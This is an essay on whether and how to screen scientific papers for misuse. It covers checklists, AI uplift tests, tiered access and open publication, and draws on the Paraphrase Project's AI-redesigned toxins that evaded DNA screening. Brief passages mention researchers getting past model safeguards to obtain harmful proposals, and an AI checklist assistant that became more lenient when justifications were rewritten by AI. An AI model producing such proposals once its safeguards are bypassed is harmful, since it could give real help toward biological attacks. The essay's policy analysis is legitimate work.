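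Machine learning has a more developed system. NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one. Authors answer each question "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers can see the answers, and the conference publishes them with accepted papers.

Two questions on the 2026 checklist concern misuse. Question 10, on broader impacts, asks whether the paper discusses possible harms to society. Its guidelines tell authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application, and suggest remedies such as controlled release. Question 11 asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets.

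Question 11, on safeguards, covers only the data and models that authors release. If authors explained a dangerous method in a paper and released nothing else, they could truthfully answer "N/A". The harm might still come up under Question 10, if they had thought of it.

"N/A" is also ambiguous. The general instructions let authors use it when a question does not apply or when the relevant information is not available, but under question 11 it means that the paper poses no such risks. Readers therefore have to rely on the short justification to learn whether the authors looked for a risk and found none, or never looked. In general, neither "No" nor "N/A" is grounds for rejection. This leniency makes sense for a checklist meant to encourage candour, and most machine-learning papers probably pose little risk. Under the separate NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which goes further, contributors should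 consider foreseeable misuse, and the conference may reject work that violates the code. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, also has authors complete a checklist when they submit.

The best evidence on how authors behave comes from a study by Happe and Cito. Its 2026 version covers papers from 2023 to 2026 that describe AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses. Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven aspects of ethics and also had two AI models score the papers to catch mistakes.

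| What the 54 papers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Measures to contain the agent during the experiment | 91% |
| Recognition of dual-use risk | 57% |
| Public release of code or attack prompts | 50% |
| Any countermeasure, including general security advice | 33% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |

Most authors were careful about their own laboratories but much less careful about how others might use their results. Of the 31 papers that recognised this risk, 77% reported no concrete countermeasure. These 31 were more likely than the other papers to give general security advice, but the difference in how often they reported concrete measures could have been due to chance.

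The study counts only the precautions that authors reported, and some may have taken precautions without mentioning them. The most generous reading counts every unreleased program as a deliberate precaution, and on that reading 70% of the papers did something to limit misuse. Penetration-testing agents are also an extreme case because they are built to attack computers, so the figures may not apply to other fields.

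The study partly supports the case for testing, because it shows that declarations don't reliably lead to action. But most of these authors already knew about the danger, so a test that only told them about it might have changed very little. A test would have to give them something more specific, such as the passage to cut, or give somebody else a reason to step in.

### The comparison with testing AI models

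Leading AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, which supporters of testing papers can cite as a precedent. Some researchers want governments to make such tests of models compulsory. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a US agency should have the power to test certain biological AI models before release, whoever paid for them, and to impose restrictions if needed. Their three reasons why voluntary assessment is not enough also apply to people who write papers: academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to assess the risk.

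Much of their design would apply here too. The evaluators would use proxy tasks, decide in advance what result would cause concern, and treat openness as the default. A rule that applied regardless of funding source would also cover the privately funded work that the July 2026 US policy leaves out.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to choosing what to test. Bloomfield and colleagues would start with models trained on large amounts of biological data using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or on especially sensitive data using less computing. Developers can look up whether a model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, and few models do. Papers have no equivalent threshold, and a single conference receives thousands of them. They would first have to be screened by topic, and that screening would make errors.

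Evaluators can also reuse the same tests across models, which makes testing faster and fairer. But a paper usually adds one or two specific things, so somebody would have to design a new proxy task for each one. A large publisher might manage this for a few dozen papers a year, but hardly for every submission.

The remedies also differ. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a model can retrain it, make it refuse certain requests, or keep it on the company's own servers and watch how people use it. Authors can edit a paper, restrict part of it, or delay it, but they can't monitor what readers do with it after publication. Developers who release a model's weights publicly, as Evo's did, can't monitor its use either.

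A small laboratory would also struggle to run the test well. Anthropic has a red team for this kind of work, but a group of five biologists may have nobody who knows how an attacker would proceed. The group would probably use an ordinary commercial model, which is likely to refuse the requests needed for the test. Hashemi and colleagues obtained harmful proposals only after getting around the models' safeguards. A group that took a refusal as a good sign would underestimate the risk, but trying to get past the refusal could make its members look like attackers to the company that runs the model.

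It is also less clear who is responsible, because developers test their own products, whereas authors would be responsible for what another company's model could do with their paper. The same manuscript could pass in March and fail in June because the company had updated the model.

### A private test or a required one

Testing can mean two different policies. In the modest version, authors run the test themselves, tell nobody, and edit the paper if they find a problem. In the strong version, a journal, preprint server or funder requires the test before release and can block the paper if the result is bad.

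The modest version of this testing, in which authors check their own papers before submission, could begin immediately. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, notes that authors are the only party no rule prevents from running an AI check, and that doing so before submission raises no confidentiality question. Tools for this stage already exist for other purposes. *APRES* (2026) describes one that revises a manuscript to make it clearer and raise its predicted citations.

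A trial at NeurIPS in 2024 came closer to what a misuse check would involve. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that compared authors' checklist answers, including the one on safeguards, with the paper itself. For each question, GPT-4 received the answer, the authors' justification and the text of the paper, and returned comments and a score. Authors submitted 234 papers, and only they saw the results. Over 70% of those who answered the follow-up survey said they would revise the paper or their answers, but only 78 responses came back, all from volunteers. Of the 52 people who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness.

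The assistant checked whether an answer matched the paper, which is much easier than finding out whether the paper is dangerous. It was also easy to fool, becoming markedly more lenient when the researchers had an AI rewrite the justifications. Authors could similarly fool a model that rates papers for misuse by softening the language and leaving the method intact. An uplift test would be harder to fool this way because the result depends on what the model manages to do with the paper.

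The main weakness of private testing is that it would mostly be used by authors who are already careful. An author who finds a serious hazard could still publish, and nobody else would know about the test.

Bloomfield and colleagues observe that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises alone to protect human research subjects or keep live Ebola virus contained. They were writing about AI models, but a supporter of compulsory testing could say the same of a paper that made a pandemic easier to cause. Editors could act on the test results with a power they already have. Happe and Cito list six computer-security conferences that reserve the right to reject papers for failing to meet their ethics requirements in 2026. A required test would give such editors evidence on which to base these decisions.

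Testing could also turn into paperwork. Happe and Cito expect that authors will satisfy many of the new ethics rules by describing harms without preventing any. Authors who had to run their own test could choose an easy task or a weak model and attach the reassuring result. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* advises journals that use AI checks to control the model and the prompt themselves and to verify the output. Under the same advice, a journal would run the misuse test itself and send any paper with a bad result to human experts, who would decide whether to hold it back.

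## The case for expert judgement and controlled access instead

A journal that tested papers with a model would still need human experts to review the worrying ones. Another approach starts with experts in the field, who may spot a hazard while a project is still being planned, when they can change the work or warn people who could reduce the danger. At publication, they can require people to apply for access to the few sensitive files and leave the rest open to everyone. The main proposals of this kind neither rule out nor require testing papers with a model. openRxiv already relies on human experts to screen potential dual-use research of concern (DURC).

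### The Paraphrase Project

The best-documented example began in autumn 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it might still work but would get past the checks at DNA synthesis companies. These companies make DNA to order, and many use software to screen each order for dangerous sequences.

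Wittmann and Horvitz used a computer to design thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their screening systems, which missed almost all of them. When Horvitz took a write-up to the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told him that he probably shouldn't distribute it, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

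For the next ten months Horvitz's group worked in confidence with suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. But a fix that caught altered ricin might have missed other altered proteins, so the group widened the test to 72 proteins of concern: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar rules, and 10 viral proteins. In July 2024 the researchers told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association, about the flaw and the fix together. That December they posted a preprint that omitted many details. *Science* published the full paper (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) on 2 October 2025.

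News reports mix two measures of detection. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the screening programs flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their original form but missed many of the roughly 76,000 altered versions. Before the fix, one program flagged only about 23% of the altered versions, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the fix, the average across programs was 72%. Science News reports that only about 3% were missed after the fix, but that figure appears to cover just the versions most likely to work as toxins. It is probably the more useful figure, because the fix was aimed at those versions. Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful.

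A misuse test of the finished manuscript would have added little here. The researchers knew from the start that they were looking for a weakness, and they reduced the danger by working for months with the people who could fix it. A test might have confirmed that the first draft was dangerous, but someone would still have had to find the right companies and persuade them to act.

### What the first submission showed about redaction

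The group wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two. By Wittmann's account, deciding what to include and how to release it then took between a year and a half and two years. The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could build better defences, and some thought nobody should share such information.

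The authors first left out the sensitive details. *Science* reportedly rejected that version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Only The Tech reports an outright rejection, but Horvitz gave a compatible account on the podcast. He said the peer reviewers asked for the withheld details even though the manuscript explained why they were left out.

When authors redact the evidence for a result, referees cannot check the result and other scientists have to take it on trust. If the paper describes a weak defence, redaction also keeps that evidence from the people who maintain the defence. Using an AI test to find a dangerous passage and then cutting it would cause the same problems if the passage was a large part of the evidence, as the sensitive material was here.

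The authors then went through the material piece by piece. Tessa Alexanian, a coauthor who works at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, said that they asked what someone might do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk. They answered this question of marginal uplift by discussion instead of by experiment. The discussion led them to release more, and Alexanian noted that the *Science* paper contains a lot of information missing from the preprint.

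The exercise also shows how much such judgments depend on the people making them. Beal, who worked on the screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, wanted to know whom the group could safely tell. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that the group reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. That rule seems sensible for a small circle of specialists, but it would be a poor one for publication if AI models greatly increased the number of people who could repeat the work that quickly.

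### How the tiered access works

The material that remained sensitive went to IBBIS, which controls access to it. There are three main kinds. The altered protein sequences might save an attacker some work. Adding a record of which sequences the screening programs caught would save more. The complete code might help most, but another laboratory would also want it to reproduce the study or build a better screening program.

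Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* and Alexanian's remarks on the podcast describe the procedure:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. An approved applicant signs a usage agreement suited to the material, with a promise not to disclose it.
4. A rejected applicant receives the reasons and can reply if they seem wrong.

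Alexanian said the aim was to decide what should rule applicants out, assuming that most should get access. Applicants without a recognised institution can offer an explanation instead. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material openly once the risk has fallen, and includes a way to pass the files to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer look after them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review permanently.

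*Science* accepted the plan, and Microsoft Research believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Most of what is known about the scheme comes from people who helped design it, speaking when it had barely started. Alexanian called it a pilot and hoped that applicants who failed would say why. The scheme has shown that a leading journal will publish a paper on these terms, which is an achievement, but it has not yet shown whether the committee can tell a good applicant from a bad one.

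Few authors could get similar funding. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed small organisation whose project closely matches this one. The organisation expected to need staff time to check each user, and possibly legal fees for data agreements and export controls. A university group without company funding would need a funder, a journal or a shared service to cover these costs.

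### Fixing a flaw before publishing it

Horvitz's group took its procedure from computer security, where researchers have long had to decide what to do with dangerous findings. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who discovers a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible, and the details are published after the company prepares a fix. Researchers usually set a deadline, since a company might otherwise do nothing. The security firm Trail of Bits, for example, gives companies 90 days under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. If a fix appears in that time, the firm publishes the details 30 days later.

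Wittmann and Horvitz's finding suited this method unusually well because the weakness was in software that its makers could change, and there were few enough makers to contact in confidence. Even so, disclosure took far longer than 120 days.

Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a flaw in screening software, unlike one in most other software, tends to affect several companies' programs at once, because it often comes from a change in biological understanding or from problems in the public data they all use. Telling one company is therefore not enough. The three belong to a consortium that maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences, and its members had already taken part in more than one joint response. They have written data-sharing agreements and are setting up a permanent working group, so the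 next researcher who finds such a flaw should have somewhere to report it.

Many biological hazards have no patch, though. Suppose a paper shows how a virus could spread more easily between people. The weakness is in the human body, so the closest thing to a patch would be a vaccine or drug, which could take years to develop and would then have to reach people willing to take it. An editor could delay the paper by 120 days, and people might be just as vulnerable at the end. Delay can help if somebody uses the time, for example to stockpile a treatment or improve surveillance, but often there is no obvious person to warn about the hazard.

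Even the repaired software will become outdated. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another coauthor, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared, and he wanted the exercise repeated every six months. Ticong notes that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that predicting which newly designed proteins would be dangerous was still a significant challenge.

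Without a patch, there is no natural date for releasing the details. Somebody may have to guard them for decades, which is why the IBBIS plan includes an endowment and a successor.

### Oversight before there is a paper

AI tests and tiered-access agreements are both normally used once a manuscript exists. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) argues that this is late in the research process, and that preprints have made it even later.

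Smith and Sandbrink argue that oversight should start when scientists design a project or apply for funding, because screening at publication is easy to avoid. Journals have sometimes stopped dangerous details from appearing. In 2014, for instance, editors, authors and US government agencies agreed to leave genetic information out of two manuscripts on a newly discovered toxin. But a scientist can post a preprint before any journal sees the work, and has little reason to prefer one server over another. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis that found only 68% of preprint servers did any screening before posting. They also found no mention of dual use or security in arXiv's description of its moderation, and knew of at least one paper that appeared on arXiv after bioRxiv had rejected it over public health concerns.

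They suggest building on preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before they begin. Preregistration is usually meant to stop researchers from changing their hypothesis to fit the results, but the form could also include questions about misuse and refer anyone who was unsure to an expert. A stricter version, the registered report, offers a better opportunity to check for misuse. A journal reviews the introduction and methods before the work begins and, if it accepts them, promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The editors could assign a biosecurity expert to this first review, alongside the statistician and other specialists. The expert might suggest a safer experiment or a safer way to report it, or advise against doing the work.

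Early review can stop a laboratory from producing a hazardous result in the first place, which no test of a manuscript can do. Once the result exists, the laboratory's members know it, the data are on several computers, and someone may already have described it at a conference.

Experts who review a project before it starts cannot know what it will find. Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that the most worrying biology tends to be exploratory, with aims and methods that scientists cannot fully set out in advance, and that preregistration currently suits research that tests a hypothesis. An expert would easily have flagged Horvitz's question, because he was asking how to defeat a safeguard. But an ordinary vaccine study that later produced a surprising result would pass the first review, so projects would still need a second review once the work was finished. Smith and Sandbrink also leave open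 whether journals should publish the reviewers' reports, which could point readers to the hazard.

For research that does go ahead, they want different access rules for different parts of the work. Scientists increasingly store their code, data and detailed protocols in separate repositories, so an author can publish the article while restricting access to one of these. Peer reviewers could see the restricted part during review. Other researchers could find a public description of it, cite it and apply for access, much as they already do for patient records. If even this seems too risky, authors could share simulated data or a harmless subset, so others can at least check that the analysis runs.

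### The 2026 proposals for data and tools

Several proposals published in 2026 involve treating sensitive parts separately. They mainly cover biological datasets and AI tools trained on them.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data by how much they expect it to help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. They cite evidence that the choice of training data matters. ESM3, a model for proteins, and Evo 2, the successor to Evo, both did worse on tasks involving certain viruses after their developers left out data on them, and further training brought back some of Evo 2's ability. The researchers propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

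| Level | Kind of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
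| 4 | Changes that make possible pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had been checked could leave. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way in England and elsewhere, although not usually to train large AI models.

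The restrictions would cover only new data. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to both privately funded and government-funded scientists. Principal investigators would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a shorter article in *Science* on the same plan, recommends that governments reassess the restrictions regularly. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

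A scientist would look up the data's level in a table, and a journal would only have to check that the authors had followed the rule, instead of testing each paper for misuse. The tiers rest on assumptions that the researchers describe as hypotheses. One is that measurements of how a virus behaves are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, though the researchers note that some models can work with only sequences. They want this assumption tested by comparing models trained with and without particular datasets. This resembles an uplift test, but researchers would run it once for each type of data instead of once for every manuscript.

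Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, apply a similar scheme to biological AI tools. They define four levels of risk and base the checks on how much of the tool a user receives. Someone who wants to download a medium-risk model would have to be identifiable and legitimate and have a reason to use it. Someone who only sends requests to the model on the developer's computers, through an API, would not need to give a reason, because the developer could still monitor how people used it. At the highest level, a person asking for a full copy would need a specific project, with supporting documents.

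These schemes control access to datasets and models, so they do not cover a hazardous method that a paper explains in a few paragraphs of text. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* comes closer to addressing this problem. It recommends that institutions and journals review high-consequence manuscripts before submission, using agreed criteria for redacting or delaying details. It also recommends putting sensitive data on platforms that have tiered access and record who uses them. Reviewers would still need judgment to apply the criteria.

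The proposals also leave unclear which data should be controlled. Jaime Yassif of NTI asks whether controlling data on human pathogens will be enough or whether controls must cover broader biological data. A narrow rule is easier for scientists to accept but may miss what a future model could learn from apparently harmless data. Managed access can also serve purposes other than preventing misuse. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, presents it partly as a remedy for American biological data being scattered across incompatible systems.

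### Objections to controlled access

Scientists who have applied for restricted data often complain about the wait. NIH committees decide who may see human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that a decision can take months. Some applicants have found the decisions arbitrary or obscure, or suspected the committees of blocking unpopular lines of research. Bloomfield and colleagues respond that a new system should guarantee a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. They would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when a delay of weeks could lead to deaths. But meeting those deadlines would require enough reviewers, and people with the right expertise are scarce.

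A committee may also favour institutions it knows. Carter and Butchello found that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Smith and Sandbrink raise the same worry about judging applicants by their institution's record. The usual reply is to have a person read each application and let researchers with no publications or no university email address offer other evidence. That flexibility makes decisions harder to predict and gives an impostor more room to invent a story. For AI tools, access through an API is probably better because it needs fewer checks and also helps scientists who lack powerful computers, but it doesn't help researchers who need the data itself.

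Some legitimate users may not apply for access. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others may not trust a system run by a foreign government.

Authors also have reasons to avoid restrictions. Many journals and funders require open data and code, so a cautious author may have to negotiate an exception. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees took years to start crediting open-source software and that most would not see a restricted release as a comparable contribution. An author's university would gain little from paying to host a tool indefinitely. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for shared platforms, and one participant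 in their project suggested that journals support such platforms for the work they publish, but neither measure would change what promotion committees value.

Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers could also invent a security concern to avoid showing fabricated or badly documented data. They suggest having independent reviewers check the restricted material, which would add to the work of the same small group of experts.

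The most serious objection is that someone dangerous could pass the checks. An applicant can lie about a project, steal a colleague's account, or be who they claim to be and still intend harm. Smith and Sandbrink note that the anthrax letters of 2001 were probably the work of one person with scientific training and access to biological materials. Such a person might have met every requirement for identity, affiliation and experience. A government with a secret weapons programme could supply its scientists with convincing paperwork or have them repeat the research.

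Supporters of controlled access expect it to turn away casual or poorly prepared attackers and to make others leave a trail, but they don't claim it will stop everyone. Bloomfield and colleagues list further defences, including tamper-resistant logs, alarms for unusual downloads, decoy files and hidden marks that identify the source of a leak. They acknowledge that hidden marks may not survive editing or laboratory work, and that an alarm is unreliable until somebody knows what normal use looks like. A trusted research environment gives stronger protection because the user never receives a copy of the data. Under the IBBIS scheme, approved applicants receive the material itself, so much of the protection then depends on their keeping to the agreement they signed.

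## The case for publishing openly by default

An access committee slows down honest scientists as well as attackers, and nobody can know in advance which honest scientists will need a result. Supporters of open publication give this problem great weight. They want journals to publish in full unless there is a strong, specific reason not to, and they would rather focus on controlling dangerous materials and preparing for outbreaks. Few of them have written about running AI models on manuscripts, so the best evidence of their likely views comes from older disputes, mainly over bird flu, and recent writing on AI and biology.

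### The 1985 directive

Openness has been the official default for US government-funded research since September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use, and officials had argued for years about restricting scientific communication. The directive drew on a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a significant amount of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but only a minor part of it came through universities and open scientific communication.

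Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and each agency must consider whether classification is needed before it awards a grant. The government may restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded research only where US statutes allow it.

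In AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, physicists welcomed the policy as a milestone. But another article of the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, pointed out a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. In a later memorandum, published by AAU as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy for research done under its contracts.

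NSDD-189 limits what the government may do but leaves editors free to refuse a paper, so a journal could already require an AI misuse test. A federal agency would seem to need a statute or a new directive to make grant holders pass such a test before publishing unclassified work.

Corson's finding also concerned a rival state that collected technology over many years and by many routes. It is good evidence that open science contributed little to that effort overall, but weaker evidence about whether a single paper could matter to a small group with an AI model.

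### The bird flu papers

The argument for openness faced its hardest test in the winter of 2011–12. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. On 20 December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its chair, Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous".

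Peter Palese, a leading flu researcher, and Taia Wang replied in the journal *PNAS* in January 2012, pointing out that a virus that spreads among ferrets will not necessarily spread among humans. virology.ws' *H5N1 facts not fear* (2012) quotes their article. They also thought the feared death rate of over 50% was far too high. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted only people ill enough to seek hospital care whose infection an approved laboratory had confirmed. Eight of the ten largest blood surveys had found signs of past infection in 0.2% to 5.6% of those tested, which suggested many uncounted mild cases.

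They added that the NSABB's choice of these two papers looked arbitrary, since journals had already published the full sequence of the 1918 pandemic virus and other work much like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. They also said that no one could realistically use the new data to make a weapon.

Other researchers disputed the claim about the death rate. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites Osterholm and Kelley, who thought the blood surveys were consistent with a rate of 30% to 80%. Even if Palese and Wang were right, a pandemic could still kill many people. WHO had recorded 345 deaths in 584 cases by February 2012, or 59%. At a hundredth of that rate, a pandemic that infected a billion people would kill about six million.

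Doherty and Thomas (2012), in *Dangerous for ferrets*, probably made the better argument. They thought that a human bird flu pandemic would almost certainly come from nature, and that surveillance teams could learn from the two studies which changes to look for in wild viruses. Restricting the results might also make laboratories reluctant to share dangerous new samples. They argued that an attacker would gain little, because flu cannot be aimed at one enemy and virologists had known for half a century how to adapt it. In any case, Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta months before anyone proposed redacting it.

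Participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva that February mostly supported their view. According to Nature's *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies* (2012), those present agreed that redaction would not work and that the full details could not be given only to selected researchers. Keim still supported redaction. The group preferred to delay the papers until safety concerns had been addressed and then publish them in full, as BioMed Central's *Transmissible H5N1 if they publish will we perish* (2012) describes. Both papers were eventually published.

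"Impossible" now looks too strong, because the biosecurity organisation IBBIS has since set up a working system for vetting applicants. But IBBIS manages the files of only one computer study, whereas flu surveillance depends on laboratories in many countries. Some of them might refuse to apply to a foreign committee for information about a virus in their own poultry.

### Whether defenders outnumber attackers

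Steffen Mueller, a Stony Brook University virologist quoted by Zimmer (2011), made the general case for openness: "I much prefer dealing with the devil I know over the devil I don't." Other scientists can only check, correct or build on work they can read. During the 2009 flu pandemic, many researchers analysed public data and posted results on blogs and wikis before journal review. *Genomics of Emerging Infectious Disease* credits this with speeding up the science. Howard Markel, a historian of medicine quoted in virology.ws' *Don’t censor influenza research*, warned that censorship would do little to prevent misuse and might hinder the response to an outbreak, whatever its origin.

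Newer proposals have raised the same worry. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic asked how the Biosecurity Data Levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would have worked in the first days of Covid. The proposal would lift restrictions in a serious outbreak, but someone would first have to recognise that the outbreak was serious.

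Computer security has dealt with this trade-off the longest. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) quotes the security researcher Ross Anderson, who wrote in 2008, "In the long run, openness improves security." Researchers without institutional backing have made significant contributions to the field because they had access to the information.

Authors still rely on this reasoning. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how public posts can influence the sources that AI search tools cite, acknowledges that manipulators might use its results but argues that defenders would gain more. Companies already sell this kind of manipulation, so attackers can buy the know-how, while defenders lack the measurements they need to decide what to fix first.

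That argument compares what attackers and defenders already have, and it is more convincing than a count of readers. People often say that defenders far outnumber attackers among the readers of a scientific paper. This is very likely true, though nobody seems to have measured it. The numbers alone would not settle whether to publish, because the expected harm from publishing is the expected number of additional successful attacks multiplied by the harm from each one.

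Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people would try and that the paper raises each one's chance of succeeding by 1 percentage point. Publishing would then cause two expected deaths if a success would kill 20 people, and 500,000 if it would kill five million. The number of honest readers doesn't change either figure.

The benefits can be just as large, which is why Doherty and Thomas's argument has force. A paper that helped health agencies prevent a tenth of the deaths in a natural pandemic of the same size would also save 500,000 lives, if such a pandemic came. The benefit depends on whether defenders can act on the paper. Surveillance teams can watch for a known change in a virus, but they can do much less with a way of defeating a vaccine when no replacement exists.

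Defenders may also lack money. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), writing about hacking tools, treats the imbalance of resources between attackers and defenders as a basic problem of dual-use research. On this view, even a small cut in the cost of an attack can be alarming. A water company with two IT staff, for example, may never read the paper that describes its weakness.

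### Materials and skill as the main obstacles

Many supporters of openness also doubt that attackers lack information. Paul Nurse, a Nobel-winning biologist, told Scientific American (*Paul Nurse we need to have a grown up discussion about biosecurity*) that the guidelines behind the bird flu dispute were "just a fig leaf", because a terrorist organisation that wanted the data could hack into a university's computers. On this view, most people who had the information would still be stopped by the difficulty of obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and getting living things to behave as planned.

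Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and builds AI systems for designing proteins, applies the argument to AI. Belshaw quotes him in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that somebody may one day use an AI-designed agent to kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people, but he is confident that an attack killing millions is not a concern for at least a few decades. Deadlier viruses generally spread less easily, and he sees no reason to think AI could get around this without long and expensive experiments that nobody has done.

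Wilke's argument is about what AI can do without new experiments, but journals publish new experiments. If people are protected because some knowledge is missing, a paper that supplied part of it would be a cause for worry. His upper limit is not very reassuring either, since he doubts only that a designed virus could do more damage than Covid, which killed many millions.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) says that the dismissiveness of biologists such as Wilke and David Bellamy, both AI experts, encourages complacency. Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, is equally critical of "doomers" who expect an AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation. He thinks AI tools already outdo experts at some design tasks, and that moderately skilled people can use them to alter existing viruses in dangerous ways. But he doesn't think the tools can invent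 a wholly new virus, or let anyone make one without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

He uses proteins designed to attach to a chosen target to show how far the skill barrier has fallen. In 2022 about one design in a thousand worked, too few for one person to make real progress in a year. By 2025 about half did, so a small team could do the work on a modest budget. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) similarly found that language models let people with little training match or beat experts on work done at a computer. Materials and hands-on laboratory work therefore make up more of the remaining barrier than they did in 2012.

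Kaelber also says the key AI tools for designing biological molecules are not chatbots. If he is right, an uplift test that gave a paper only to a general-purpose frontier model could miss how a capable attacker would use the paper.

His main recommendation is to get better at stopping pandemics of known viruses, since the same defences would work against most of what AI could help someone make. Wilke wants similar measures: early surveillance, routine vaccination, faster vaccine development, new antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air. Unlike checks on manuscripts, all of these would save lives even if no attack ever came.

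The supply chain is the other place to act, but it has gaps. Edward You worked on US guidance for DNA suppliers after joining FBI headquarters in 2008. The guidance became a voluntary framework, published in 2010, and he writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that its approach still stands. Suppliers are meant to ask what a customer is ordering and why, but he says he and his colleagues did much less on the second question. Some suppliers do not screen at all, and the Paraphrase Project found that good screening software could miss redesigned toxins. Lawfare discussed the case for making screening compulsory in a podcast on the data levels. Until that happens, anyone who opposes checks on papers because the materials are hard to get is relying partly on screening that suppliers can choose to skip.

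The argument barely applies to computer security, because an attacker with a laptop and a paper on a new hacking method may need no special materials.

### A very harmful paper and a slow defence

The case for openness is weakest for a paper that is very unlikely to appear but could do enormous harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which concerns a technology that would let people cause catastrophic destruction with widely available materials. If such a technology existed, open science would endanger civilisation. Kaelber's position depends on the materials staying hard to get. Decades without a catastrophe cannot show whether publishing such a paper would be safe, because almost all the papers published in that time were not that dangerous and almost all their readers did not have today's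 models.

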